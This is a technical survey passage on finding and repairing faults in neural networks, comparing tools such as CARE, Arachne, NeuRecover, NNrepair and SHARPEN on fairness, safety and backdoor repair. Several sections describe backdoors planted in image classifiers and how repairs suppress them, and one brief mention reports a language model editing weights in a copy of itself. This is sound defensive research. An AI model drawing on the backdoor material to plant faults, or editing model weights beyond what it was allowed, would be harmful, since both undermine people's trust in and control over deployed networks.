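Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to explain how an input affects an output. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, applied the same reasoning to hidden neurons and replaced the output with a measure of misbehaviour. Their tool, CARE, first checks whether a network has a required property. If it does not, CARE calculates the causal attribution of every hidden neuron $x$:

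$$\mathrm{ACE}^{y}_{do(x=\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x=\beta)]$$

The definition of $y$ depends on the property. For fairness, CARE takes pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected feature such as sex, and $y$ is the difference between the network's scores for the favourable answer. For a backdoor, $y$ is the score of the class the attacker wants. For a safety property, $y$ is the score of the class the property requires. A high $y$ is good in this last case, and the paper does not explain whether CARE reverses the ranking for it.

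CARE estimates the average by sampling inputs and running them with the neuron held at a fixed value. It repeats this for each neuron, then selects the 10% of neurons with the highest results. The selection can span several layers, whereas NNrepair, an earlier repair tool, works on one layer at a time. The 10% limits how many neurons are repaired and is not an estimate of how many are faulty.

The repair searches for better weights for the selected neurons by particle swarm optimisation. Each of 20 particles is a complete set of candidate weights, with a position $\vec{x}_i$ and a velocity $\vec{v}_i$. At each step it is drawn towards the best position it has found itself, $\vec{p}_i$, and the best that any particle has found, $\vec{p}_g$:

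$$\vec{v}_i \leftarrow 0.8\,\vec{v}_i + R(0,0.41)(\vec{p}_i-\vec{x}_i) + R(0,0.41)(\vec{p}_g-\vec{x}_i), \qquad \vec{x}_i \leftarrow \vec{x}_i+\vec{v}_i$$

$R(0,c)$ is a random number between 0 and $c$. The best position is the one with the lowest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{UB} + \alpha\,(1-\text{accuracy})$$

where UB measures the undesirable behaviour, for example as the share of inputs that violate a safety property. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy matters. The search stops when the property holds, after ten steps without improvement, or after 100 steps. CARE then rejects the repair if accuracy has fallen by more than three percentage points.

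Sun and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network of 139 neurons that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its rate of favourable predictions differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men, above the 1-point limit they set for the example. CARE generated 12,400 samples and ranked the hidden neurons in about 120 seconds. A few stood out, including the eleventh neuron of the third hidden layer and the third neuron of the fifth. CARE selected 13 neurons, and the search ended at step 17, when the difference had fallen to 0.70 points. Accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

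CARE reduced unfairness by 61.9% on average across all tests, but three of the six fairness cases stayed above the limit of 1 point. It cut the success rate of three backdoors from over 98% to under 1%. It also repaired three ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Before the repair, these networks violated a safety property on all 10,000 inputs chosen to test them, and afterwards they violated it on under 1%.

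The backdoor tests covered only the dense layers, in which each neuron receives input from the entire previous layer. Sun and colleagues left out the convolutional layers because these tend to extract local features such as edges and textures. The successful repairs show that changing the dense layers was enough to suppress the backdoors, but not that the backdoors were located there, since CARE did not examine the other layers in these tests.

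### Keeping the repair and changing the locator

A repair could succeed because of the search rather than the choice of neurons. To test this, Sun and colleagues ran the same search on neurons chosen at random, on neurons chosen by gradient, and on all the weights at once. The search over all weights had the same time limit as CARE's. The table averages their published results. Each cell gives the improvement in the target property, followed by the percentage points of accuracy lost.

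| Task | Causal | Gradient | Random | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (6 cases) | 61.9%, 1.5 | 73.6%, 17.8 | 73.7%, 11.8 | 67.8%, 20.1 |
| Backdoors (3 networks) | 99.5%, −0.1 | 27.4%, 0.2 | 6.4%, 2.3 | 36.2%, 0.4 |
| Safety (3 networks) | 99.8%, 0 | 35.7%, 0 | 24.4%, 0 | 74.2%, 0 |

Over all 12 cases, choosing neurons causally improved the target property by 80.8%, and choosing them at random improved it by 44.5%. The paper's text gives 47.6% for random choice, apparently from before a bug affecting one of the aircraft networks was fixed. The text also gives an improvement of over 90% for the gradient method on that network, but the corrected table gives 14.5%.

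The causal ranking clearly helped with backdoors and safety. In the fairness cases, its advantage was that changing the neurons it selected left most correct answers intact. Every alternative improved fairness more on average but reduced accuracy far more. On the census network, changing randomly chosen neurons removed 99.5% of the racial disparity and lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, while CARE removed 72.2% and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so a search can score very well by damaging the network enough.

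Some of that advantage may come from the set-up. Sun and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each network based on CARE's performance, then used the same value for the other locators. A higher $\alpha$ might have preserved more accuracy with those locators. In the fairness cases, the gradient method also ranked neurons by their effect on the favourable score rather than on the difference between two people's scores. The experiment included no method based on hit spectra, so it does not show whether interventions locate faults better than counts do.

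In a later test, choosing neurons at random did much worse on larger networks. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares repairing the highest-ranked neurons, the lowest-ranked and a random selection. Its tool, SHARPEN, uses a different ranking method and a different search. In VGG13, an image classifier, repairing the top neurons cut a backdoor's success rate by 99.1%, while repairing random ones cut it by 0.5%. In a small census network, the same two repairs cut racial unfairness by 90.8% and 36.4%. A small network can apparently be repaired at many different neurons, so a successful repair of one is weak evidence of where the fault was.

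### What other groups found when they ran CARE

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduces a rival tool and tests CARE on 35 ACAS Xu networks. CARE repaired on average 95.8% of the 500 failures it was given for each network and 95.5% of 5,000 others not used in the repair, so the repairs generalised. They also changed the network's output on 13.4% of a separate set of test inputs.

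CARE's original evaluation also tested one of these networks on the same safety property. Both papers report that CARE repaired all the sampled failures. The original paper checked 10,000 previously correct inputs and found that none violated the property after the repair. The rerun counted every changed output and found changes on 35.7% of inputs. Aircraft advice can change without violating the property, so the second measure gives a better idea of how much the repair changed the network's behavior.

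The reruns gave conflicting results on adversarial inputs. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, CARE repaired between 0 and 18% of adversarial failures on MNIST and at most 11% on CIFAR-10. But when Sun, Chen and colleagues ran it, CARE cut the success rate of adversarial attacks by 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and by 96.2% on traffic signs. The most likely reason is that they aimed all their attacks on a given network at one class, such as "airplane". CARE can then use the score of that class as $y$, as it does for a backdoor. When failures end in many different classes, there is no single score to use. Causal attribution therefore seems to suit failures that share one wrong output.

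The review *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025) points out that causal repair has no standard benchmark or agreed measure of success. It calls for shared datasets and metrics, which would make disagreements like these easier to resolve.

### Which value to impose

The attribution depends on $\beta$, and the CARE paper gives no rule for choosing it. The lamp network shows how much this can matter. Without any intervention, it fails on 3.1% of inputs. With one neuron held fixed, the failure rates are:

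| Neuron held fixed | At 0 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 46.9% | 37.5% |
| $h_2$ | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| $h_3$ | 0% | 37.5% |

At 0.5, all three neurons have the same attribution. At zero, CARE ranks the faulty neuron, $h_3$, last because it orders neurons from highest attribution to lowest. The healthy neurons have high attributions at zero because the network depends on them. $h_3$ can be identified as faulty because fixing it makes the failures disappear.

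A high attribution therefore shows that a neuron influences the misbehaviour, but not that the fault is in that neuron. DeepFault has the same limitation. This may matter less for repair than for diagnosis, because a repair search may be able to change the misbehaviour through an influential neuron even if the fault is elsewhere.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues partly solve the problem of choosing a value. They vary the imposed value evenly between the variable's minimum and maximum, and use the average result as the variable's baseline. If they know more about which values are likely, they can weight them accordingly. CARE dropped the baseline, so a neuron with no effect scores the network's ordinary average of $y$ instead of zero. This ranks it above any neuron that reduces the misbehaviour when held at a fixed value.

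Another option is to try several values and see whether any removes the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this for language-model agents, which carry out a task in a series of steps. It replaces one step of a failed run with several alternatives in turn, re-executes the later steps that depend on it, and blames the step if any alternative leads to success. Applied to a single failure of the lamp network, this criterion would still blame too many neurons. On test C, setting $h_3$ to 0 gives the correct answer, but so does setting $h_2$ to 0.5. Only averaging over many inputs separates the two, since holding $h_2$ at 0.5 throughout makes the network fail more than a third of the time.

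### Activations that no input can produce

On test B, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 0.3. If a tester sets $h_1$ to 0.5, both neurons are active, which no pair of lamp readings can produce. The network then outputs "left", but this is poor evidence of how it behaves on real readings.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from zero. Each value is natural on its own, so restricting $\beta$ to a neuron's normal range does not solve the problem. Grant and colleagues prove that repeated interventions of this kind will eventually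 leave the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

Leaving that region is sometimes harmless, for example when the next layer's weights cancel the change, but it can also produce a false explanation. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three ReLU units, in which inputs of class A activate the first or second unit and inputs of class B activate none. They then shift the preceding layer's values for a class B input by the average difference between the classes. The network then outputs "A". In one of the two cases, however, this output comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input of either class activates, so the intervention does not show how the network recognises natural class A inputs.

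The same could happen in fault localisation. A neuron that is zero on every real input can have a high attribution if its outgoing weights are large, even though it has never contributed to a failure. Hit spectra can reveal this with little computation, because such a neuron has $a_f = 0$. Counting and intervening can correct each other, because counts show whether a neuron was active during the failures and interventions show whether its activity could have mattered.

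Grant and colleagues also tried to keep interventions closer to natural states by penalising the distance from them. In a synthetic test, this reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the interventions still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. The method requires a hypothesis about which variables the network represents, so it cannot be used directly to rank all neurons. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. They advise researchers to report how far their interventions are from natural states and to repeat the interventions in different contexts.

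### Neurons that matter only together

Intervening on one neuron at a time can understate the role of neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose the lamp network had an exact copy of $h_3$ with the same weight to the left output. The network would then fail on one input in 24. Holding either copy at zero would reduce this only to one in 32, the original rate, because the other copy would still cause failures. Holding both at zero would remove every failure. A tester who examined the copies separately would attribute a quarter of the failures to each and leave half unexplained.

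The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the blame more sensibly. It is the average change from fixing a neuron, taken over every order in which the neurons could be fixed. Fixing either copy first removes failures on 1/96 of all inputs, and then fixing the other removes them on another 3/96, so each copy has a Shapley value of 2/96, or half the total. However, the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron. Even testing only pairs would take about 5.8 billion interventions on the largest network in the CARE experiments, which has 107,595 neurons.

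SHARPEN uses an approximation, Deep SHAP, that estimates the contributions of a whole layer in one backward pass through the network. For a backdoor, it makes these estimates on an infected network and on a clean copy, then ranks neurons by the difference:

$$C(j) = \lvert S_{\text{faulty}}(j) - S_{\text{clean}}(j) \rvert$$

This is more specific to the fault than CARE's attribution, because a neuron that is equally influential in both networks scores zero. But a defender who had a clean copy could use it instead of repairing the infected one. The approximation also replaces actual interventions with a calculation based on reference activations, so it loses some of the directness that made the causal approach attractive.

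In a related method for debugging programs, Navaratnarajah and colleagues change a piece of code together with sets of other pieces, which can reveal a cause that changing the piece alone would miss. They count any change from the original failure as evidence, even if the test still fails. For neural networks, *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024) builds causal graphs of the interactions between neurons and suggests using them for repair. Such a graph could indicate which combinations of neurons are worth testing.

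### Cost on larger networks

CARE's ranking takes longer per neuron in a larger network, because each intervention requires running many inputs through the network and every run takes longer. Sun and colleagues describe the computation as proportional to the number of neurons, which is true only of the number of interventions. When Sun, Chen and colleagues timed CARE, ranking took 43 seconds on VGG13 with the small images of CIFAR-10, and 34,324 seconds, or about nine and a half hours, on the slightly deeper VGG16 with much larger images. The repair that followed failed, cutting the success rates of three backdoors by less than 2%. SHARPEN located its neurons on VGG16 in 12 seconds and cut the success rates by 87 to nearly 100%.

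Vares and Johnson write that the complexity of causal models grows exponentially with the number of variables and dependencies. This is compatible with the proportional growth in computation that Sun and colleagues give, because the two statements concern different tasks. CARE starts with a known causal graph and changes one neuron at a time, so it avoids the exponential growth but misses joint effects.

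The review suggests using faster hardware and smaller, compressed networks to reduce computing time. It also discusses CCBR, a 2024 method that traces how the output would have changed if neurons had behaved differently. CCBR then searches for repairs that balance several objectives, which addresses the trade-off between removing failures and preserving accuracy. However, Vares and Johnson list heavy computation and occasional losses of accuracy among its limitations, and are uncertain whether it can be used on larger networks.

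Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead speed up the calculation of each average by approximating it from the network's output at the average input and the curvature around that point. On an MNIST network, each calculation took 3.04 seconds with the exact curvature and 0.04 seconds when they estimated the curvature from the outputs at nearby points. The formula assumes smooth activation functions, but ReLU has a kink at zero and no curvature elsewhere. A tester could also use hit spectra to shortlist neurons and intervene only on those. This would avoid most of the runs, but it would miss any faulty neuron left off the shortlist.

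## Locating weights and layers by trying to repair them

A repair tool identifies part of a network as faulty when changing that part removes the failures and preserves the correct answers. In the lamp network, setting the weight from $h_3$ to the left output to 0 does both. Like CARE, the tools in this section first rank weights or neurons and then search for better values for the highest-ranked ones, so the repair also tests the ranking.

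The repair rate is the share of failing inputs that the changed network gets right, and the break rate is the share of previously correct inputs that it gets wrong. Because they are shares of different totals, a small break rate can cancel a much larger repair rate. If a network is right on 9,000 of 10,000 images, a break rate of 1% means 90 new failures, which cancels a repair rate of 9%.

### Weights next to the output

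The version of Arachne that Sohn, Kang and Yoo published in 2019 as *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* considers only the weights between the last hidden layer and the outputs, which shortens the search. Sohn and colleagues also expected changes in earlier layers to do more damage, because every later layer depends on those layers.

Arachne calculates two numbers for each weight. One is the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs, which measures how much a small change to the weight would reduce the error. The other is the forward impact, which is the weight times the activation it carries. Arachne keeps the 20 weights with the largest gradients for each failing input, then selects the Pareto front, which consists of the weights that no other candidate beats on one measure while at least matching them on the other. On test C of the lamp network, $h_3$ is the most active neuron,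 so with a standard loss its two outgoing weights tie for the largest gradient. Its weight to the right output is zero, so it has no forward impact. This leaves only the weight from $h_3$ to the left output, which is clearly the faulty one.

A particle swarm, the kind of search CARE uses, then looks for new values that maximise

$$\frac{N_{\text{patched}}+1}{L_{\text{fail}}+1}+\frac{N_{\text{intact}}+1}{L_{\text{pass}}+1}$$

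$N_{\text{patched}}$ is the number of previously failing inputs that the network now gets right, $N_{\text{intact}}$ is the number of previously correct inputs that it still gets right, and the two $L$ terms are the losses on each group. The losses guide the search even when no answer has changed yet.

Sohn and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers whose training they had stopped early, one each for clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They made 30 attempts per network to repair one failing input without breaking any of 200 correct ones. Arachne succeeded in 20%, 63% and 37% of attempts respectively. Choosing weights by gradient alone succeeded less often, and choosing them at random never succeeded. The random baseline was weak, though, because it could change only as many weights as there were failing inputs, here one, while Arachne could change every weight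 in its Pareto front.

Arachne did better with five failures of the same kind, succeeding in up to 83% of attempts. On CIFAR-10, it cut the number of cats classified as dogs by 27.5% in the training images and 21.3% in the test images. The break rate was close to zero, but Sohn and colleagues measured it on the same 200 inputs that guided the search. Over the whole test set, the average repair fixed 106 images and broke 98, while on Fashion-MNIST it fixed 67 and broke 89. Retraining the CIFAR-10 network on the same few inputs fixed 549 images and broke 452. This improved accuracy more than Arachne did but changed far more answers.

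### Weights that stopped helping

In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) trace Arachne's new failures to its ranking of weights, which uses only failing inputs. A weight that matters to a failure may matter just as much to many correct answers. Their tool NeuRecover compares the trained network with a copy saved one training pass earlier. An input has regressed if the earlier copy got it right and the trained network gets it wrong, and improved if the reverse is true.

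NeuRecover ranks the weights of all fully connected layers by how much they changed between the two copies, and by gradient and forward impact on each group of inputs. It takes the top of each ranking and combines the resulting sets:

$$W = (R \cap D) \setminus I$$

$R$ is the set of weights that rank near the top for both gradient and forward impact on the regressed inputs, $I$ is the corresponding set for the improved inputs, and $D$ is the set of weights that changed most. A selected weight has therefore changed a lot and matters to inputs the network has just started getting wrong, but is not among the weights that matter most to inputs it has just started getting right. This selection leaves out much of the evidence because it ignores inputs that were already wrong. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 network got 1,912 test images wrong, and only about 490 of them had been right one pass earlier.

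Tokui and colleagues tested three architectures on the same three image collections, after 5 and 10 training passes. NeuRecover had a lower break rate than their own implementation of Arachne in 12 of the 18 cases, and its highest break rate was 9%, compared with 40% for Arachne. Even so, accuracy rose in only 7 cases. In the VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, trained for 10 passes, NeuRecover repaired 16.7% of the failures (about 320 images) and broke 4.1% of the correct answers (about 330). Retraining with extra images raised accuracy in all nine published comparisons.

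NeuRecover is more useful when avoiding new failures is a priority. When the repair targeted the same network's failures on cats, NeuRecover repaired 4.6% of them and broke 0.5% of all correct answers. Arachne repaired 33.2% and broke 3.7%, and retraining repaired 17.3% and broke 4.9%.

The choice of weights only partly explains why NeuRecover breaks few inputs. Tokui and colleagues also changed Arachne's search objective to use the proportions of inputs repaired and kept intact instead of the counts. When they restored Arachne's objective but still selected weights with NeuRecover's method, the break rate for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.1% to 18.7%. They did not test randomly selected weights, so the experiment cannot show how much better it is to select weights using the training history than at random.

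### Restoring a usual activation pattern

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) infers what a neuron should do on a given input from the inputs that the network classifies correctly, since nobody specifies this in advance. For each class, a decision tree learns which neurons in a layer are usually on or off. If the network misclassifies an input and that input does not fit the pattern of its correct class, *NNrepair* suspects that the neurons that differ are faulty.

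Their example is a network with two hidden layers:

$$N_0=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0+2x_1), \qquad N_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_0+x_1)$$

$$N_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2N_0-1.5N_1), \qquad N_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5N_0+3N_1)$$

$$y_0=-1.5N_2+2N_3, \qquad y_1=2.5N_2+1.5N_3$$

The network predicts class 0 if $y_0 > y_1$ and class 1 otherwise. The input (1.5, 2) belongs to class 0, but both outputs are 12.7, so the network predicts class 1. On the correctly classified inputs of class 0, $N_2$ is off and $N_3$ is on. On this input $N_2$ is on, with a value of 0.875, so it is suspected of being faulty.

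NNrepair then scores each connection into $N_2$ by the average size of the signal it carries on failing inputs, minus the average on passing ones. The connection from $N_0$ scores 2.0 and the one from $N_1$ scores 2.81, so the second is the target. To switch $N_2$ off, the change $\delta$ to that weight must satisfy

$$2 \times 2.5 + (-1.5+\delta) \times 2.75 \le 0$$

A constraint solver finds a value that also keeps the passing inputs within their pattern. With $\delta=-0.4$, the weight becomes −1.9 and the network outputs 0.

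Repairing the last layer requires no pattern, because the correct class determines which output should be largest. In real networks, NNrepair makes a separate repair for each class and combines them. Usman and colleagues compared repairing the dense layer before the outputs with repairing the last layer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the targeted kind of image, with the change on ordinary test images in brackets.

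| Images to repair | Layer before the outputs | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | +0.20 | 0 |
| MNIST, with backdoor trigger | +1.81 (−0.01) | +45.56 (−3.11) |
| MNIST, adversarial | +3.87 (−4.15) | +10.40 (−3.14) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, with backdoor trigger | +0.81 (+0.02) | +3.77 (−0.61) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | +0.34 (−0.07) | +0.27 (−0.27) |

The only large gain was on triggered MNIST images, where accuracy rose from 10% to 56%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Usman and colleagues tried several ways of combining the repairs and reported the one that did best on the test images. They did not compare against repairing randomly chosen weights. They did compare NNrepair with retraining, using a tool called MODE on the ordinary MNIST images. MODE improved the weaker of two networks by 0.37 points and made the stronger one worse by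 0.40, while NNrepair improved them by 0.20 and 0.02.

### Choosing layers before neurons

Usman and colleagues conclude that no single layer works best for every network and kind of failure. In NNrepair, the tester has to choose the layer. SHARPEN, the 2026 tool that uses Shapley values, ranks the layers first. The score of layer $l$ is the difference in contribution between the faulty network and the clean copy, averaged over the layer's $M_l$ activations:

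$$C(l)=\frac{1}{M_l}\sum_{k=1}^{M_l}\bigl\lvert S_{\text{faulty}}(k)-S_{\text{clean}}(k)\bigr\rvert$$

It ranks neurons within the top layers by their individual differences. It then runs CMA-ES, a search that tries random changes to the selected weights and gradually concentrates on the combinations that work. The search penalises remaining misbehaviour, lost accuracy, unusual activations and large changes.

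Sun, Chen and colleagues report that SHARPEN cut the success rates of three backdoors in VGG13 by an average of 98.7%, while accuracy fell by about 1%. In ResNet18, a traffic-sign classifier, success rates fell by almost 100% and accuracy rose by 4.7%. The worst side effect was in VGG16, where removing one backdoor lowered accuracy by 11.3%. SHARPEN also cut the success rates of adversarial attacks by 95% and 99.8% in two networks, and reduced unfairness by an average of 78% in two small networks.

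Choosing a layer first reduces the number of weights to search and makes side effects easier to control. It also keeps NNrepair's constraints linear, because changing weights in two consecutive layers would introduce products of the unknown changes.

The drawback is that a neuron cannot be selected if its layer is ruled out. SHARPEN's averaging can cause this, because a strong difference in a few activations may hardly affect the score of a large layer. A late convolutional layer in VGG16 has about 100,000 activations for each image, compared with 4,096 in a dense layer. In the VGG16 case study, the two highest-scoring layers were the dense ones near the output. Sun, Chen and colleagues repaired these and two convolutional layers with relatively high scores.

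Late layers also have an advantage regardless of where the fault is. Their activations depend on everything before them, so a fault in an early layer can produce large differences in a late one.

If a fault spans several layers, a repair to one layer may have to compensate for the other layers, or may fail. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, instead split the network into smaller networks and repair one layer in each, while trying to keep the total change small.

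Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested whether a diagnosis can choose the right layers to retrain. He divided a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 into seven groups of layers and measured the loss gradient in each group on the 453 test images the network got wrong. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that the three groups with the largest gradients were the ones to retrain. He retrained all 35 possible sets of three groups. In one run, the set with the largest gradients fixed 62 failures and caused 55 new ones, a net gain of 7, which ranked 11th. The best set gained 18 and the worst lost 20.

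The ranking had some value. Sets that included the top-ranked group gained 6.2 on average, while the other sets lost 1.4. Pasichnyk also concludes that the lowest-ranked groups are dangerous to retrain, although two of them belonged to the second-best set. The effects are small, at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and the order is unstable. One set gained 22 in an earlier experiment and 9 in this one. The test used one network and retrained whole layers, so its results provide little evidence about tools that change a few weights.

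### What a clean reference requires

Sun, Chen and colleagues had clean copies of their backdoored networks because they planted the backdoors themselves. They trained each network for 100 passes, then for another 10 with triggered images mixed in. The faulty network started from the clean copy's weights, so each neuron in one had an obvious counterpart in the other. A clean network trained separately would not work as well, because its neurons could learn the same features in a different order.

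The method thus suits a team that has kept an earlier version and wants to know what later training changed, but not someone who has downloaded a network and suspects a backdoor. NeuRecover also needs an earlier copy, but that copy can have faults of its own, and anyone who trains a network can save one. For adversarial inputs and unfairness, there is usually no clean version. The SHARPEN paper describes a general comparison between inputs that violate the property and inputs that do not, but gives details only for backdoors.

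### Do the chosen weights matter?

As with CARE, the best check on a ranking is to run the same search on the same number of weights chosen at random. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) did this for a vision transformer, an image classifier with the architecture that language models use. RepTran multiplies Arachne's two measures by a score for the neuron each weight is attached to. The score is high if the neuron is active on failures and its activity varies by a different amount on failures than on correctly classified inputs. The table gives averages over 18 groups of failures, such as images of one class mistaken for another.

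| Selection | Weights changed | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Both rankings clearly find weights that are better for repair than random ones, but changing these weights also does more damage. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RepTran repaired 20 of the 21 test images in the most frequent confusion. The break rate was 0.9%, meaning that about 80 of the 9,118 images previously classified correctly became wrong. Ishimoto and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable, but it is reasonable only if the targeted failures are much more serious than the new ones.

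SHARPEN passed a similar check. On adversarial inputs, repairing its top-ranked neurons cut the attack's success rate by 95%, while repairing random neurons or the lowest-ranked ones cut it by less than 1%. In the fairness tests, repairing its chosen neurons with a different search algorithm also reduced unfairness by 87%, though accuracy fell slightly more, so the result did not depend on one particular search.

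These comparisons held the layers fixed or let the tool choose them. Ishimoto and colleagues repaired the last of the transformer's 12 blocks, partly because their neuron scores were highest there, but did not try the same repair in the others.

### One failure, several repairs

A successful repair shows that changing certain weights or layers is enough to remove the failures, but the fault may have begun elsewhere. In Arachne's experiments, Sohn and colleagues created the faults by stopping training early, which affects weights throughout a network. Arachne still removed failures by changing a few weights in the last layer, the only layer where it could locate a fault. In the networks that Usman and colleagues repaired, the backdoor came from 600 altered training images, and changing the last layer's weights suppressed it only because those weights come after whatever the network had learned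 from the images.

NNrepair's example network also has more than one repair. Instead of changing the weight into $N_2$, a tester could raise the weight connecting $N_3$ to $y_0$ from 2 to 2.1. This also corrects the failing input and preserves all four correct answers. The two repairs are in different layers, and nothing in the five inputs favors either as the location of the fault.

Usman and colleagues use a sixth input, (0.6, 1), which belongs to class 1, to illustrate an adversarial failure in the repaired network. Calculating the original network's outputs shows that it classified this input correctly, so the first repair caused the failure.

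| Input | Correct class | Original $y_0$, $y_1$ | Weight into $N_2$ changed | Weight into $y_0$ changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | 0 | 12.7, 12.7 (wrong) | 14.0, 10.5 (right) | 13.4, 12.7 (right) |
| (0.6, 1) | 1 | 5.1, 6.9 (right) | 5.9, 5.6 (wrong) | 5.4, 6.9 (right) |

The sixth input is a reason to prefer the second repair, but it does not show that the weight into $y_0$ was at fault, because a later layer can often compensate for an error in an earlier one.

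Research on language models suggests the same. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that once it was known which layer was edited, knowing where an intervention had located a fact explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model correctly identified the damaged matrix in a copy of itself, but its repair capped the extreme weights instead of restoring their original values, and also changed 19 other matrices.

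A repair is stronger evidence of where the fault lies if the same search fails on random weights and in other layers. Those failures suggest that the repaired place has some special connection with the network's errors, but it may only carry the faulty signal. For example, a neuron in a late layer might carry the signal of a backdoor learned in earlier layers.

### Testing around a repair

A weight or layer that can control the failures is a useful target for testing even if the fault began elsewhere. If a repair changes the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ by $\delta$, it adds $\delta$ times the activation of $i$ to the sum that $j$ receives. When that activation is zero, the repair does not change the network's output. Tests of the repair should therefore activate $i$, preferably on inputs where the two largest outputs are close, because a small change can reverse their order.

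Suppose a search on the lamp network changes the weight from $h_3$ to the left output from 1 to −1, instead of to 0. All the original failures disappear. But when both lamps are above 0.75 and the left one is brighter, $h_3$ now subtracts too much from the left output, and the network answers "right". It fails on one input in 32, the same rate as before the repair. Rerunning only the old failing tests would miss these new failures, although one in four new inputs that activate $h_3$ would fail.

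The tester can also run the old and new networks on the same unlabelled inputs and examine only those on which they disagree. As in DeepXplore, at least one network must be wrong on each of these inputs. This finds answers that the repair fixed and answers that it broke, but it misses inputs on which both networks give the same wrong answer.

Arachne's results suggest that, after a repair, the class the network had wrongly predicted needs new tests most. When Arachne repaired a network that mistook cats for dogs, about half of the newly misclassified test images were dogs. When it repaired one that mistook shirts for T-shirts, about half were T-shirts. In each case, the repair had partly moved the boundary between the two classes.

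Even a small change to the weights can be unsafe. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects a point but can alter the network's behaviour considerably elsewhere. Damage can also build up over several repairs. Sohn and colleagues tried to repair 20 failures of a fully trained CIFAR-10 network one after another, and 15 attempts succeeded. None of the successful repairs broke any of the correct inputs used in its search, yet accuracy on separate images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. One repair lowered accuracy by 0.64 points and another raised it by 0.28, so a tester needs to check each repair on inputs not used in its search before deciding whether to keep it.

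## Checking localisation against faults whose place is known

A repair can succeed away from the place where the fault began, so checking a localisation method requires already knowing that place, and nobody knows it for natural failures. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* adds that an unsuccessful repair of a natural failure is just as hard to interpret, because the method may have missed the fault, or the failure may have no cause in the weights that an edit could remove. Researchers therefore test these methods on faulty training programs that come with a recorded fix, and on trained networks whose weights they damaged themselves.

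### Watching values during training

*DeepLocalize* looks for mistakes in a training program by checking its numbers after each batch of examples as it runs. It goes through the layers in order and averages each one's output before and after the activation function. It then checks the loss and accuracy, and finally works backwards through the layers, checking the weights and their updates. An average is abnormal if it is infinite, not a number, repeatedly zero, or unchanged over the last 50 batches. DeepLocalize stops at the first abnormal value and reports the layer and the stage of training.

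One test case is a small classifier that never learned. The developer had left out the activation functions of both layers and chosen a loss function meant for predicting quantities instead of classes. After about two seconds, DeepLocalize reported a problem in layer 2 during the backward stage. This is more a hint than a diagnosis, because the developer still has to work out that the loss function is calculated just before that stage.

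Wardat, Le and Rajan tested DeepLocalize on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It detected a fault in 34 and located it correctly in 21. The stopping rules built into Keras, the framework these programs used, together detected 32 and located none. All 40 programs were faulty, so the test did not measure false alarms. DeepLocalize took about 17 minutes per program on average, while the Keras rules together took under two.

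DeepLocalize sometimes detected a fault but reported it in the wrong layer. In one program the learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the tool reported an error in layer 2, before the activation function. The tool finds the first visible symptom, which can appear in a layer with no fault.

### Changing one layer at a time

Mutation-based localisation changes a network on purpose and looks at which answers change. Ghanbari and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2023 with a tool called deepmufl, which changes layers one at a time and scores the effect. Changing a sound layer mostly turns right answers into wrong ones, while changing a faulty layer may also turn wrong answers into right ones. A simple way to score this is to adapt the Ochiai formula. If a change corrects $k_f$ of the $F$ failing inputs and breaks $k_p$ of the correct ones, the score is

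$$\frac{k_f}{\sqrt{F\,(k_f+k_p)}}$$

The lamp network has only one hidden layer, but the same score works for single neurons. Holding $h_3$ at zero corrects every failure and makes no right answer wrong, so $h_3$ scores 1. Holding $h_1$ or $h_2$ at zero corrects no failure and makes many right answers wrong, so both score 0.

As with CARE, the result depends on which change the tester makes. If the tester doubled the output of $h_3$ instead, all the failures would remain and a few new ones would appear, so the faulty neuron would also score 0. A tester therefore has to try several kinds of change in each place.

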